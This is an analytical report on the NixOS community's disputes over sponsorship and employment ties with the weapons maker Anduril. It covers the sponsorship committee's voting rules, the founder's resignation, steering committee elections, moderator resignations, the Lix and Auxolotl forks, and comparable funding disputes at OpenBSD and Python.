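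Others made a more direct case for Anduril. One LWN reader thanked the company for publishing a version of NixOS for Nvidia's Jetson computers and for fixing a kernel crash that would have taken the reader weeks or months to solve. Another argued that weapons can be defensive, and that refusing to work with their makers leaves innocent people exposed. A third asked whether the objectors also opposed arming Ukraine. In the thread *NixCon NA 2024 is getting sponsored by Anduril*, a contributor wanted more military money to go into technology with civilian uses, since new technology is usually paid for that way.

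A fairly good answer to Dolstra's question about code and money is that a company that contributes a bug fix gets the same software as everyone else, while a sponsor also gets publicity. NixCon NA's invitation to sponsors, *NixCon North America*, offered brand exposure and a chance at "recruiting top talent". This is hard to reconcile with the board's position that sponsorship was an acknowledgement rather than advertising. It also made the dispute more than symbolic for people such as the contributor who wrote, in *Should organizations relating to the defense sector being able to sponsor NixOS?*, that companies like Anduril should recruit somewhere else.

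His worry about where to stop is harder to dismiss. An early draft of the policy, by a moderator known as piegames, barred companies "heavily or primarily involved" in military, intelligence or weapons work. Another participant noted that Microsoft is heavily but not primarily involved, and that Amazon and Google also supply armies. Amazon's cloud business had just granted the foundation about $9,000 a month for a year, so a rule covering every military supplier would have meant giving up about $108,000 to avoid taking $5,000 from Anduril. Contributors suggested narrower tests, such as whether military work makes up most of a company's business, and one thought people could easily agree on how to classify 90% of firms under that test. That is probably right, but the project would still take far more money from firms that do some military work than it refused from a firm that does little else.

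### Five seats and four votes

By early April some of the contributors who released NixOS and ran its servers had gone on strike. On 7 April the two sides held a public call that lasted more than three hours. *Sponsorship Policy Discussion, 2024-04-07* (2024), the notes from that call, shows how they arrived at a voting rule. They agreed fairly easily that a committee should vet sponsors, but disagreed about whether the moderators and the marketing team should sit on it and whether one objector should be able to block a sponsor.

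Supporters of a veto thought a majority vote would allow the committee to offend nearly half the community. Opponents replied that a member who can block anything has no reason to seek agreement, and that outsiders would find it easier to influence one person than a majority. Ron Efroni, a board member, proposed requiring a larger majority as a compromise. A demand for a seat for gender minorities nearly prevented a deal, but those making it gave way.

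The NixOS Foundation's *Event Sponsorship Policy*, published on 10 April, gives an event's organisers two seats on a five-member committee that reviews sponsors, and gives the board, the moderators and the marketing team one seat each. If NixCon's permanent project leads are involved, they take one of the organisers' seats. The organisers email the committee about a proposed sponsor at least two weeks before the event, and members have at least a week to object in writing. An objection must be specific to the sponsor and explain why the sponsorship would impede the NixOS mission. If the members cannot agree, they vote, and the sponsor needs at least four of the five votes.

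Two objectors can therefore block a sponsor, because only three members are left to vote in favour. An abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against, since the rule counts members in favour, not the share of votes cast. The organisers and the board have three votes between them, so they also need the vote of the moderators' or the marketing team's representative to approve a sponsor. The table compares this rule with two others for the same five seats.

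| Rule | Votes needed | Objectors needed to block | Can the organisers and the board accept a sponsor alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Adopted policy | 4 | 2 | No, they need one more vote |
| Veto for each member | 5 | 1 | No, they need both other votes |

The new policy changed how sponsorship decisions were made, though some contributors thought that nothing had changed. In February the organisers and the board had accepted Anduril by themselves. Under the new rule, the same three votes in favour, with the moderator against, would have sent the decision to the marketing team. One contributor wrote in the thread *NixOS Foundation Event Sponsorship Policy* that the moderator was the only member likely to speak for the community, and that the other four could outvote them. Efroni had made the same point more kindly on the call, saying that an unhappy moderation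 team would "just need to convince one other representative".

### Was it quick?

The foundation's stated aim was clear and prompt decisions without "protracted deliberation". The policy should achieve that when nobody objects to a sponsor, because the organisers send an email, wait a week, and the committee never has to vote. Ryan Lahfa, an observer at the board's meetings, estimated on the April call that voting on all of an event's sponsors would take 15 to 30 minutes.

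The policy works less well with a sponsor like Anduril. On the shortest permitted timetable, the organisers write to the committee two weeks before the event, and an objection can arrive one week before. The committee then has seven days to argue and vote, with no deadline before the event itself. The 2023 crisis came in the last three days, and this timetable would allow another in the last week. The draft by piegames would have made the organisers publish the names of proposed sponsors two weeks ahead, but the final policy does not require them to tell anyone outside the committee, so contributors could again first hear of a sponsor from an advertisement.

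The two-week notice rule would also force organisers who raise funds late to turn money away. For the 2024 event, Determinate Systems, a company that Dolstra co-founded, confirmed its sponsorship 14 days ahead, and three other sponsors, including Anduril, confirmed six days ahead. The rule might not have excluded Anduril for lateness, however, because the board had known of its interest since January.

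A larger gap is that objectors must appeal to the project's mission, but the project had not agreed on one. Tom Bereknyei, who had proposed the Apache model and helped edit the final text, had been asking contributors for months what the project's goals and mission were. Théophane Hufschmitt, the board's secretary, said in March that the draft did not rule anyone out in principle, though it would quite likely rule out Anduril. The policy sets out who decides and how many votes are needed, but the committee has to work out its own grounds for a decision.

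The policy covers only official events, so it did not apply to Anduril's donations. The company had given the foundation €5,850, according to a contributor who complained about it, and ranked among the top donors on its fundraising page. However, unlike the open letter, the policy covers companies that give talks or run booths at events as well as sponsors.

### The rules at Apache and Rust

The Apache Software Foundation wants to avoid deliberation too. Its sponsorship policy, quoted in the same 2023 thread, *NixCon 2023 Sponsorship Situation from the NixOS Foundation*, is deliberately basic so that the foundation can apply it quickly and equally, "without the need for exceptions or board votes". The policy contains no test of a sponsor's ethics, but Apache reserves the right to decline any sponsor at its sole discretion, without giving a reason.

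Apache's combination of basic conditions and the freedom to refuse without explanation lets it decide quickly, without having to defend a general rule about weapons makers. It also gives contributors no grounds for appeal, because they can't show that Apache applied its reasons inconsistently if it never gave any. When the NixOS board borrowed the rule in 2024, it applied only the basic conditions, which it read as grounds for accepting Anduril. The same model would have let it refuse without explanation.

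The April policy draws more on the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, an academic conference on the social effects of computing. The conference's steering committee members also have at least a week to object to a sponsorship, and must give evidence that it would impede the conference's mission. Bereknyei thought the procedure was sound but noted that ethics was the conference's whole purpose, while Nix was a piece of technology.

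Neither model addresses what a donor may get in return. The Rust Foundation, which supports the programming language Rust, is stricter on this point. Under its *Donation Acceptance Policy*, it refuses unlawful money, gives donors no authority over its governance, and checks contributions against its conflict-of-interest policy. The NixOS policy had no conflict-of-interest check, and this soon became a separate grievance.

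### The founder's company

In 2022, Dolstra had co-founded Determinate Systems, which sells products and services based on Nix. Contributors suspected that Anduril was a customer. On 10 April, the day the policy came out, the contributor Samuel Dionne-Riel asked Graham Christensen, another co-founder, whether the two companies had ever had a relationship. According to Alden, Christensen replied that such a question was "pretty much impossible to answer because NDAs [non-disclosure agreements] are a thing". Some LWN readers took this as a yes, but it proves nothing either way, and no evidence of a contract came out during the dispute.

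A participant in the thread on the new policy argued that the lack of an answer was the problem. Whatever one thinks of Anduril, a board member whose company works with it should disclose this and withdraw from the decision. Such a rule would have affected others besides Dolstra. The NixOS Foundation listed Determinate Systems, Flox, Tweag and Numtide among its board members' affiliations, and the first three sponsored NixCon North America.

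On 21 April a group of anonymous authors and named signatories published a letter that asked Dolstra to resign from the board and stay away from the project for at least six months. They said they would support a fork if he refused. They accused him of using his standing as founder to overrule decisions that others were supposed to make. Their main example was the March meeting, where they said he and Christensen had arrived 45 minutes late and reopened the question of whether to limit sponsorship at all, after everyone else had agreed. More than 100 people had signed the letter by the end of the month.

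The notes of that meeting only partly support this. Dolstra first accepted the draft's core ideas, with changes by Bereknyei. He reopened the question only after Christensen called keeping Anduril out of the conference a significant mistake. But Bereknyei had also objected to the draft earlier in the meeting. The moderation team told Alden that the letter described its situation fairly well. The team blamed hostility from some community members more than the board, although it agreed that Dolstra had impeded several attempts to improve matters.

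Dolstra replied on his company's blog, which irritated contributors who thought the board should have heard first. He called the claim that Determinate Systems sought outsized influence "patently false", since he was the company's only employee on the five-member team that develops Nix. He did not say whether Anduril was a customer.

Eelco Dolstra left the NixOS Foundation board on 30 April. The remaining members wrote that he had stepped down "amicably and in mutual agreement" with them, and promised to appoint a constitutional assembly within 14 days. The assembly was to design a new structure to take over sponsorship, conflicts of interest and moderation, and its work led to an elected steering committee. The $5,000 sponsorship and the military ties were only part of the cause. A reader of LWN's *Eelco Dolstra steps down from NixOS Foundation board* (2024) observed that most complaints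 concerned moderation and overridden decisions. But the sponsorship raised the question of who was entitled to decide, and nobody could answer it.

### When the funder decides

Funders can also end the relationship. In 2001 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding security work on open-source software through the University of Pennsylvania. Part of the grant of more than $2 million paid for work on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, told the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* that the source of the money made him uncomfortable. He tried to convince himself that the grant meant half a cruise missile did not get built. The Nix contributor made a similar argument about military money 21 years later.

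DARPA halted the funding within weeks. De Raadt blamed the interview, while the agency cited a review of the project and world events. The timing supports de Raadt's explanation but does not prove it. The project lost support for a developers' gathering in Calgary the next month, which it held anyway with help from donors. It kept the code already written but lost the developers' next few months of pay.

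The funder's terms were the obstacle for the Python Software Foundation, which supports the programming language Python. The foundation applied to the US National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, for $1.5 million to improve the security of Python and of the site where programmers download its packages. The agency recommended the project for funding, but the terms required the foundation to affirm that it would not run programmes that "advance or promote DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in violation of federal anti-discrimination law.

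The foundation announced in October 2025 that its board had voted unanimously to withdraw. It explained that the condition would have covered everything it did, not just the security work, and that the agency could have reclaimed money already spent if it found a breach. The risk depended on who would interpret the clause, even if it only required the foundation to obey the law. Having to repay $1.5 million it had already spent could ruin an organisation with a budget of about $5 million a year.

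A committee like the one at NixOS would not have caught this problem, because it judges who the sponsor is, and the Python board had no objection to the National Science Foundation itself. Projects that take government grants, military or civilian, need someone to read the conditions, especially any that apply beyond the funded work or let the funder take money back.

### Military money in AI research

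The sums in AI research are much larger, and the funder's influence starts earlier. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), David Gray Widder, Sireesh Gururaja and Lucy Suchman studied grant solicitations, the documents in which an agency describes the work it wants to fund and invites proposals. They closely read solicitations that the US Department of Defense published between 2007 and 2023, focusing on those aimed at AI researchers, and traced how the language changed. They also examined a subset of DARPA's calls about AI on the battlefield.

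They found that funding calls labelled as basic research, which is supposed to have no particular application, still tied the work to fighting wars. They also describe a recurring pattern they call "one small problem", in which a solicitation praises the progress of some military technology, then presents a remaining difficulty as a reason for more funding. In their view, the basic research label lets academics avoid the moral questions they would face if they were openly working on weapons.

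A solicitation shows what the department hoped to get, but researchers may interpret a call to fit questions they already wanted to study, and much of what they publish has civilian uses. The study cannot show how often a grant changed what someone worked on, or whether the results reached a weapon. It does weaken the argument that money for basic research comes with no purpose attached.

This kind of money can also reach an open-source project without a sponsorship offer, so there is no logo on a conference website and nothing for a sponsorship committee to vote on. The OpenBSD grant went through a university. A researcher on a defence grant may also release code or a model, or send patches to a project whose maintainers do not know about the funding.

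## Can an elected steering committee settle a dispute over military ties?

The assembly that the NixOS board promised in 2024 wrote a constitution, which gives most decisions to a committee of seven elected members. This settled who would decide, but not whether the project should have ties to weapons makers. The committee has only partly answered that question. In 2025 it banned Anduril from recruiting on the project's forum, and it kept a member who had gone to work for the company. It was slow to decide most other things, largely for reasons that had little to do with weapons.

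### Who decides what

NixOS's *Nix Governance Constitution* gives the Steering Committee authority over technical and community matters and leaves money, legal work and trademarks to the NixOS Foundation's board. Both must approve any policy on which sponsors are eligible, which the board could previously set alone, so the committee cannot refuse weapons makers' money by itself. The committee alone controls the official forum and chat channels, so it could act on Anduril's job advertisements without the board.

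| Decision | Votes needed from the seven members |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions, such as a forum rule | 4 |
| Sponsorship policy | 4, plus the board's approval |
| Blocking a new board member | 4 |
| New election for all seven seats | 4 (empty seats count in favour) |
| Removing a committee member | 5 |
| Changing the constitution | 5, plus the board's approval if its own powers change |

As under the sponsorship policy, an abstention or an empty seat works as a vote against, except in a vote on a new election.

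Only contributors can vote. They qualify if, in the previous four years, they have written at least 25 commits (recorded changes) that the project accepted, or have merged a change themselves. People who organise events or run servers can ask for an exception. A candidate needs endorsements from at least three other voters, and the candidate and endorsers must include four people who are not paid by the same company, so a firm cannot put up a candidate backed only by its own staff.

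The constitution also limits each employer's staff to one seat after an election, or two if somebody changes jobs later. These limits stop a single company from taking over the committee, but they apply regardless of what the company makes, so a committee of seven members from seven different arms manufacturers would be allowed. Candidates must disclose potential conflicts of interest before the election. The constitution has no general rule requiring members to withdraw from votes on their employers, although this is the committee's custom.

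In the first election, in November 2024, 450 people voted, according to the Nix Election Committee's *Results for the Nix Steering Committee Election 2024* (2024). Turnout was 56% of about 800 eligible voters. One forum member called the turnout "brutal", and another replied that it was only 37% in Debian's leadership election that year. The winners included Gabriella Gonzalez, a programmer who later wrote the frankest account of the committee's problems, and Tom Bereknyei, who had argued for an Apache-style sponsorship rule earlier that year. Bereknyei received one of the three one-year terms, which the constitution gives to the lowest-ranked winners.

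### The recruiting ban

In 2025 an Anduril employee posted a job advertisement on the NixOS forum titled *Anduril Industries' Electromagnetic Warfare Team is Hiring*. The employee said that Anduril configures all its services with NixOS, and answered questions about security clearance and open-source work. One reader was interested but could not move to California. Others were angry. A Danish reader asked whether the employee would help the United States invade Greenland, and 69 people liked the question.

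The moderators passed the problem to the committee, which banned Anduril from recruiting on the forum. It locked the thread and told the moderators to remove any future Anduril advertisements. It also said it was still working on a general policy with "clear rules that don't single out any one company".

The committee named one company, so it did not have to define "military company", a problem that had troubled the sponsorship debate. But if another missile maker advertised, the committee would have to vote again. Anduril's supporters could also argue, with some justification, that the project treated the company worse than its competitors.

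The ban stops only one form of the publicity that the 2024 open letter opposed, and Anduril's engineers can still post on the forum.

A participant in the later thread *Call for full re-election of the Steering Committee* argued that excluding Anduril was a token gesture that would not affect the company or change American policy, and that people who wanted to do so should turn to elections. Exclusion probably would not affect Anduril, which can advertise elsewhere. But many opponents wanted to keep the project from being associated with the company and did not expect to hurt it.

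But they did not agree on what counted as association. A contributor to the thread *Anduril's threat is existential* noted that some people thought the dropped conference sponsorship and the recruiting ban had already put enough distance between Nix and Anduril. Others disagreed, and still others disliked that the project had considered these measures at all. People were also divided over whether a committee member's job at Anduril counted as association.

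### A committee member joins Anduril

Bereknyei began leading Anduril's Nix team on 25 August 2025. Posting as tomberek in *SC member @tomberek works for Anduril*, he wrote that he had told the committee the week before. He considered leaving his LinkedIn profile unchanged to avoid a row, but decided to be truthful and updated it on his first day. The committee made no announcement, and contributors learned of the job when a forum member found the profile and asked why nobody had told them.

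The Nix Steering Committee's *Statement on a Steering Committee member joining Anduril*, from September 2025, accepted that members must publicly disclose a change of employer. The committee did not blame Bereknyei, because the project had no register in which he could have recorded the change, though the committee said one was nearly ready. It did not want a change of employer, even to a controversial one, to endanger a member's seat. It listed four checks against abuse: members recuse themselves when they have a conflict of interest, a majority can expel someone whose new job breaks the limits on shared employers, a supermajority can expel anyone, and voters can choose somebody else.

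The limits on shared employers did not apply to Bereknyei because he was the only Anduril employee on the committee. The other members could have expelled him by supermajority, but Gonzalez said confidently that none of them would vote for it. The remaining options were recusal and the next election.

In the thread *SC member @tomberek works for Anduril*, Gonzalez argued that the new job weakened Anduril's position because Bereknyei now had to withdraw from every vote that involved the company. This is true of some votes but not others. In a vote to lift the recruiting ban, Anduril's supporters would lose a likely vote and need four of the other six members. But a new restriction on Anduril would also need four of those six, so Bereknyei's withdrawal would have the same effect as a vote against it.

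The recusal custom also covered votes but not necessarily the discussion before them, in which, by Gonzalez's own account, one persistent objector could often stop a proposal. The committee did not publish how members voted, so contributors had to take its word that he had recused himself.

Critics objected mainly to the late disclosure. One wrote that the committee was supposed to restore trust and could not do so by hiding unpleasant facts. Another participant, who was not worried about Bereknyei himself, pointed out an inconsistency in the rules. Candidates have to disclose conflicts of interest because voters are supposed to care about them. Voters still care after the election, so members should announce any change. That argument seems right, and it applies whether or not the new employer does military work.

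Some critics went further. In the thread *A statement from members of the moderation team*, a forum member alleged a "military overtake of community" and called the six other committee members, who had known about the job, complicit. There is little evidence of a takeover. The same committee banned Anduril's recruiting that year, and Bereknyei held his views before he took the job. A forum member described him as the candidate most permissive towards Anduril when he first stood for election. Bereknyei wrote that he could not think of an issue he would decide differently because of his employer. That may well be true, but it would not reassure people who already disliked his decisions.

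Defenders of Anduril's place in the project appealed to pluralism. One participant wrote that no military contractor had ever tried to exclude him from the community, so he saw no reason to help exclude one. He also considered the use of weapons a political question for the state. Other members reported his post and the forum hid it for a time, which he took as confirmation of his point. Bereknyei said people had told him they stayed out of governance for fear of being targeted by a public mob. It is hard to know how many people felt this way, because those who stay silent leave no record.

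### Why the committee was slow

Gonzalez left in autumn 2025, halfway through a two-year term. She explained in *Steering Committee Retrospective* (2025) that she could not make progress on policies she had campaigned for, even when a supermajority of the committee favoured them.

She thought seven members were too many and would have preferred five or even three. In a large committee, people assume somebody else will volunteer, the few who do volunteer burn out, and it takes a long time to collect a majority, even on small matters such as who should write a public statement. Several members also wouldn't formally vote for a proposal until everyone agreed, so an issue usually died if one member objected or stalled.

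The committee had also decided to "speak with one voice", so it could not make substantive public statements until a majority approved the text, which explains much of its silence during controversies. It did not publish its final votes or ask members to sign its statements. Gonzalez thought public votes would have broken many of the deadlocks, because members would have had to defend their positions to contributors.

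Public votes would also have exposed absenteeism. Gonzalez wrote that many members were often unreachable, even during a controversy. Because decisions need four votes, absences make them harder to pass. If two of the seven members are missing, four of the remaining five must agree, and if three are missing, any one of the remaining four can block a decision.

A smaller committee would be quicker to convene but would represent fewer groups. In a proportional election for seven seats at once, a group can win one with just over an eighth of the votes. With three seats, it needs just over a quarter. In a project divided over military ties, the smaller committee could leave one camp without a member and give it a good reason to reject the committee's decisions. Julien Malka, who joined the committee after Gonzalez left, regards proportional voting as the root of the problem. Malka argued in the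 August 2026 edition of *Steering Committee Report* (2026) that it fills the committee with people who have openly disagreed with one another, so there is no stable majority and every topic needs a long discussion.

### The moderators resign

Five of the seven moderators resigned in September 2025, shortly before the second election. Another then withdrew for personal reasons, leaving one person to moderate the project's spaces. The NixOS moderation team's *A statement from members of the moderation team* accuses committee members of stalling some moderation decisions, subverting others, and pressing for action against particular people and topics. It also says the committee tried to remove moderators without giving a reason and to install a candidate the team had rejected as unsuitable. The constitution gave the moderators no way to appeal against the committee, so they left.

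A committee member known as roberth replied that the moderators had been acting on opinions and personal considerations instead of the code of conduct, and had refused to be accountable to the only body above them. He doubted that an elected committee should answer to unelected moderators, but conceded that the committee needed to be more open.

The statement does not mention Anduril, but the military dispute probably contributed to the breakdown, since the moderators had to police the arguments about it. When the committee banned Anduril's recruiting, it also complained that some members repeatedly posted inflammatory comments, and it advised the moderators to deal with them more actively. Christina Sørensen, a contributor who was then standing for the committee, wrote in *Another NixOS Election Cycle*, without naming a source, that she had heard some members wanted her moderated harder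 because she had criticised their undisclosed conflicts of interest. But the moderators' main complaint was about who controlled moderation, and a committee that disliked criticism on any subject could have caused the same conflict.

After the resignations, 82 contributors signed a petition, *Call for full re-election of the Steering Committee*, to re-elect all seven members. It was a single sentence that declared a loss of confidence and did not mention Anduril either. The committee could have approved the re-election by a simple majority, but two formal votes failed. Opponents of the petition noted that five of the seven seats were already up for election, and argued that elected members would never dare make an unpopular decision if a protest could end their terms.

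Voters filled the five seats that autumn, re-electing Bereknyei and choosing four new members: Sørensen, Malka, Philip Taron and K900, one of the moderators who had resigned. All four new members had signed the petition. Four votes were enough to call a full re-election, but a week after taking office, Malka concluded in *Steering Committee Report* (2025) that a vote to call one would fail even with Malka's support. At least one other signatory must have changed their mind once they had a seat.

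### The core team disbands

The new committee became more open, but it was still slow. Sørensen wrote the policy for transparent voting and opened up the minutes and decision logs. She writes in *Stepping Back from the NixOS Moderation Bootstrap Process* (2026) that the committee agreed in December 2025 to appoint a temporary team to handle moderation and recruit permanent moderators. She cast the only vote against. The temporary team started in April 2026, seven months after the resignations, and included one of the moderators who had resigned. Malka had spent months refining the plan until six of the seven committee members accepted it, and recalled that only two other members then had any contact with the new team.

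Gonzalez had expected public votes to break deadlocks. They may have helped, but they did not make people do the work after the vote.

A separate group, the Nixpkgs core team, looked after the project's package collection. It started in September 2025 with four members. K900 left to join the committee, another member left in January 2026, and the remaining two disbanded the team that August. They said they were burning out and that only one person had actively applied to join. They thought the committee didn't delegate properly but also wasn't engaged enough to make the decisions itself. They complained of micromanagement, poor communication and uncertainty about what they were allowed to decide, and said no single incident was to blame.

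Committee members disagreed about this in the thread *The SC's role in the disbandment of the Nixpkgs core team*. John Ericson, who had served since 2024, called the charge of micromanagement "objectively false" and said the team had barely been on the committee's agenda. Sørensen accepted the criticism and said the committee kept causing such departures. Both could be right about the facts, since a committee that rarely discusses a team can still harm it by leaving it waiting for decisions. Malka also took the team's side and said the committee should have left some decisions to others. For example, it voted on how NixCon's sponsorship tiers could be sold, which Malka thought was a matter for the foundation and the organisers.

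Members of the core team said it disbanded because of burnout and poor delegation, which would have been problems even without the dispute over military ties. The dispute may have contributed indirectly. Malka thought that some steering committee members, especially those remaining from the first committee, deeply distrusted the moderators and the core team. Some of this distrust came from the quarrels of 2024 and 2025, many of which involved Anduril.

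### What do contributors think?

In the argument over Bereknyei's job, someone claimed that more than 99% of the community opposed the military-industrial complex. The claim rested on 234 signatures, 232 from the 2024 open letter and two from another letter. A newcomer with no stake in the dispute rebutted it in the thread *SC member @tomberek works for Anduril*. The open letter states that signing it does not mean the signer personally opposes the military-industrial complex. The percentage also describes only people who signed a letter, not the whole community. For comparison, 2,290 people had answered the 2024 community survey, and the list of package maintainers had 4,619 names.

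The 232 signatures equal about 5% of the number of maintainers and 52% of the number of people who voted in 2024. Neither percentage is an estimate of opinion, because people could not sign against the letter. But the signatures show that a substantial group cared enough about military advertising to sign a protest.

Voters can use their ballots to support or oppose candidates, but not policies. In 2025 the project used the single transferable vote, a proportional system in which voters rank the candidates. A candidate who reaches a quota wins a seat, and any votes above the quota pass to those voters' next choices. The weakest candidates are then eliminated one at a time, and their votes also pass to the next choices. The quota is roughly the number of ballots divided by one more than the number of seats, so with 443 ballots and five seats it was about 74.

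According to a forum member's ballot count in *Results for the second Nix Steering Committee election 2025* (2025), Bereknyei was the first choice of 39 voters, the third-highest total among 24 candidates, and he needed about 35 more votes from people who had preferred someone else to win a seat. But 159 voters (36%) ranked him last, compared with the roughly 18 expected if voters had filled the last place at random. The next most unpopular candidate was ranked last by 53 voters.

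This system is designed to give minorities of voters seats, so a candidate can win even if a third of voters rank them last. Voters discussed replacing it with approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable. Critics answered that a popular candidate could then recruit four allies with the same views and take all five seats. Approval voting might have removed Bereknyei, but it might also have given the larger camp every seat.

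Some of the 159 voters who ranked Bereknyei last may have been punishing the first committee rather than opposing Anduril. Bereknyei was its only member on the ballot, and most of the moderators had resigned in protest against it a few weeks earlier. Open opposition to the arms industry did not guarantee a seat either. The anonymous *NixOS SC Election Guide* recommended the candidate nyabinary partly for passionate opposition to the military-industrial complex. Nyabinary received 20 first choices and 41 last choices, the third-highest number of last choices, and did not win a seat.

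Ranking two dozen people is also a lot of work. A member of the foundation's board spent about four hours reading what the candidates had written, even after skimming many parts, and one contributor said they ran out of time and did not vote. Some voters sorted the candidates into good, bad and unknown, then shuffled each group. The top and bottom of such a ballot probably mean more than the middle.

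These figures are consistent with a large minority strongly objecting to an Anduril employee holding office, a smaller minority strongly supporting him, and most voters caring more about other issues. They do not show what contributors think of Anduril's sponsorship, patches or advertisements, because the ballot had no questions about those. A poll could ask about each separately, with an option for people who do not mind.

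The constitution already provides for polls on one subject, the project's official statement of values, but a substantial change needs 90% agreement. If 443 people voted again on a proposal to refuse all ties with weapons makers, 45 votes against would defeat it, only six more than the number who ranked Bereknyei first. Such a rule would therefore have to come from the committee and the board.

Only some members also face election each year. Under the constitution's timetable, the 2026 election covers four of the seven seats. Bereknyei's new term runs until 2027, so only a resignation, five votes for his removal or a full re-election would end it sooner.

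## What do forks and walkouts achieve?

Contributors who object to a project's military ties, and cannot change them through a sponsorship rule or an election, can still leave. Some stop contributing, some withdraw code they control, and some start a fork. In each case, the company they object to keeps its rights to the software under the licence. The loss affects the project's remaining maintainers and users, so leaving mainly puts pressure on them.

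### What a fork can copy

Anyone can copy an open-source project's code in minutes, and many developers do so on GitHub to prepare a change for the original project. Researchers call a copy that develops separately, often in competition with the original, a hard fork. Hard forks are rare. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, cites a 2012 study that found only 13 from before 1998. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) examined whether copies had kept failed GitHub projects going. Half of those projects had at least 400 copies, but even a project's most popular copy usually had few stars, and hardly any copies carried on the work.

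A fork gets the code but not the reviewers, servers, name or users. Those are most of what matters for Nixpkgs, the package collection behind NixOS. *NixOS 26.11 released* (Scrumplex and yayayayaka, 2026) reports that 3,348 people wrote 73,910 commits in the roughly six months before the December 2026 release, or about 400 a day. Somebody has to review those changes, build the packages and run the servers that deliver them. A fork without reviewers would start to fall behind immediately. It also could not use the NixOS name, because the NixOS Foundation controls the trademark.

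Those who stay also lose something, so the threat of a fork gives contributors bargaining power. Foster quotes the software writer David Wheeler, who compares a fork to a vote of no confidence in a parliament or a call for a strike. How much power contributors gain depends on who makes the threat. Suppose three of the fifty contributors to the lorry-packing program review nearly all the patches. If those three left, patches would pile up within weeks, whereas the maintainers might barely notice the loss of thirty occasional contributors.

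In either case, the missile maker that uses the program could stay with the original or switch to the fork, and it could take fixes from both. A fork usually inherits the original's licence. Nix is under the LGPL, a copyleft licence, so its forks cannot simply add a ban on military use.

### Lix, Auxolotl and other versions of Nix

On 27 April 2024, six days after the open letter that threatened a fork of Nix, the blogger Xe Iaso called a fork inevitable and doomed, as Alden reported. Two forks soon appeared, and only one failed.

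Package maintainers who had left Nix started Auxolotl, organised by Jake Hamilton, from a copy of Nixpkgs. On 9 May an LWN reader called it credible because of Hamilton's long record in Nix, though it had no code of its own yet. Five days later the group archived its copy of Nixpkgs. It told users that it would build its own package collection from scratch instead of rebranding Nixpkgs, and advised them to return to Nixpkgs for now (Auxolotl, 2024). It also archived its copy of the Nix tool to avoid duplicating work, and directed people to Lix.

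Lix forked only the tool, a much smaller job than maintaining a package collection. More than ten people had been working on it since early February, so it wasn't a reaction to the April letter, though they announced it in early May. A participant in the NixOS forum thread *Lix* described it as a months-old response to years-old problems. Another thought Nix had been improving and that a few more months of work could have brought everyone in Lix back with full rights. The Lix developers kept the two disputes separate, and an agenda from 29 April in Lix's *Discussion notes* lists "Nix foundation politics" among the prohibited items.

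Lix's stated aims were technical. According to gkaklas's *tldr lix 2.90 release*, the first release started from Nix 2.18 and was meant to be faster and have fewer bugs while still running existing Nix code. LWN's *Lix makes its second release* (2024) reports that the next one included a change to the Nix language that Nix had adopted from the fork. Such sharing is normal and friendly between projects, but it means that work done in the fork can reach everyone who uses Nix, including Anduril.

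Lix differs most from Nix, the project it left, in how it is governed. According to its *About Us* (2026), Lix has no "benevolent dictator for life" and no small foundation board that governs the community "(or fails to do so)". A core team of four handles technical direction and administration, and a community team of five handles moderation and publicity. Members must disclose conflicts of interest and withdraw from the decisions affected, and each core team member publishes a declaration. One of them, for example, runs a Nix consulting business through a cooperative. Nix contributors had wanted these rules during the argument over Dolstra's company. Lix invites readers to ask for an update once the declarations are more than 56 days old, but they were already 70 days old when it dated the page 2 September 2026.

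Lix also needed an organisation to hold its money and machines, and chose the Association Française Nix, a French non-profit that a Lix developer had set up that summer (Lix, 2025). The association collects donations and gives Lix a legal presence in the European Union.

The effects of having a small team are clearest in testing. In October 2025 the slowest 1% of test jobs on Apple computers waited 22 hours or longer, and the developers asked for help with macOS. Lix's *2026-07-27* (2026), the minutes of a governance meeting, records that the team decided in July 2026 to label its macOS support "degraded". The installer was broken in many ways. One participant noted that without an installer Lix would not support any system other than NixOS, and another found that acceptable for the time being. The minutes also mention that the team had disagreed over a policy on large language models but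 had since resolved the disagreements. So a fork has internal disputes too, though four people can probably settle them faster than seven elected members who ran against each other.

Lix has lasted more than two years, and in 2026 its developers were planning a conference. But its users still get their packages from Nixpkgs, and Lix's developers added Lix there themselves, according to *lix*, Bezarius's message attached to the change. A participant in the thread *The Alternative Implementation Problem* called Nixpkgs Nix's "killer app" and said its network effect makes radical changes hard. The two projects also share people. Lix's community team includes K900, who won a seat on the NixOS steering committee in 2025, and piegames, who drafted the first sponsorship policy.

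Some versions of Nix exist for other reasons. In the discussion of domenkozar's *Announcing Snix*, about another implementation, a reader divided the list into a few that were separate mostly for social reasons and others meant to take the software in a different direction. Dolstra's company, Determinate Systems, did not need a walkout to create its commercial distribution of Nix, which comes with an installer and promises of stable support for some features. When Dolstra answered the April letter by inviting people who felt unwelcome to join the company's community, several contributors took it badly, and one titled their resignation "Leave the Determinate Systems community".

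### The maintainers who left

Alden counted 24 maintainers who had left Nixpkgs by 29 April 2024, including Mario Rodas, who had contributed more than 250 packages. The count covers only people who asked to be taken off the list of maintainers. A participant in the thread *Major Nixpkgs contributor leaving* suspected that most unhappy contributors were winding down without telling anyone, which seems likely because it takes less effort than asking to be removed.

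It is also hard to know why they left. Some objected to Anduril, and others to Dolstra's leadership or the constant arguments. Alois Wohlschlager was explicit about the reason. In *maintainers*, the message attached to the resignation, Wohlschlager wrote that it was becoming clear that improvements to Nixpkgs "will benefit disproportionately the weapons industry". Wohlschlager also apologised for not listening to colleagues who had left earlier, and wished people in the weapons industry better uses for their skills. The departure left the packaging of VLC, a popular media player, without a listed maintainer.

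The number of contributors kept rising after the walkout, but for a while it rose more slowly. The spring 2023 release had 1,867 contributors, according to LWN's *NixOS 23.05 released* (2023). The release six months later had 2,162 (figsoda and Lahfa, 2023, *NixOS 23.11 released*), and the release of 31 May 2024 had 2,491 (Wang and Thalheim, 2024, *NixOS 24.05 released*). Most of that last period came before the April letter, so the number of contributors was growing by about 15% every six months when the crisis began.

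Over the next eighteen months, the number of contributors grew by only 10%, to the 2,742 reported in *NixOS 25.11 released* (jopejoe1 and Maroni, 2025). At the old rate, it would have reached about 3,800. *NixOS 26.05 released* (yayayayaka and jopejoe1, 2026) counted 2,842 contributors, and the number then jumped by 18%, to 3,348 in December 2026.

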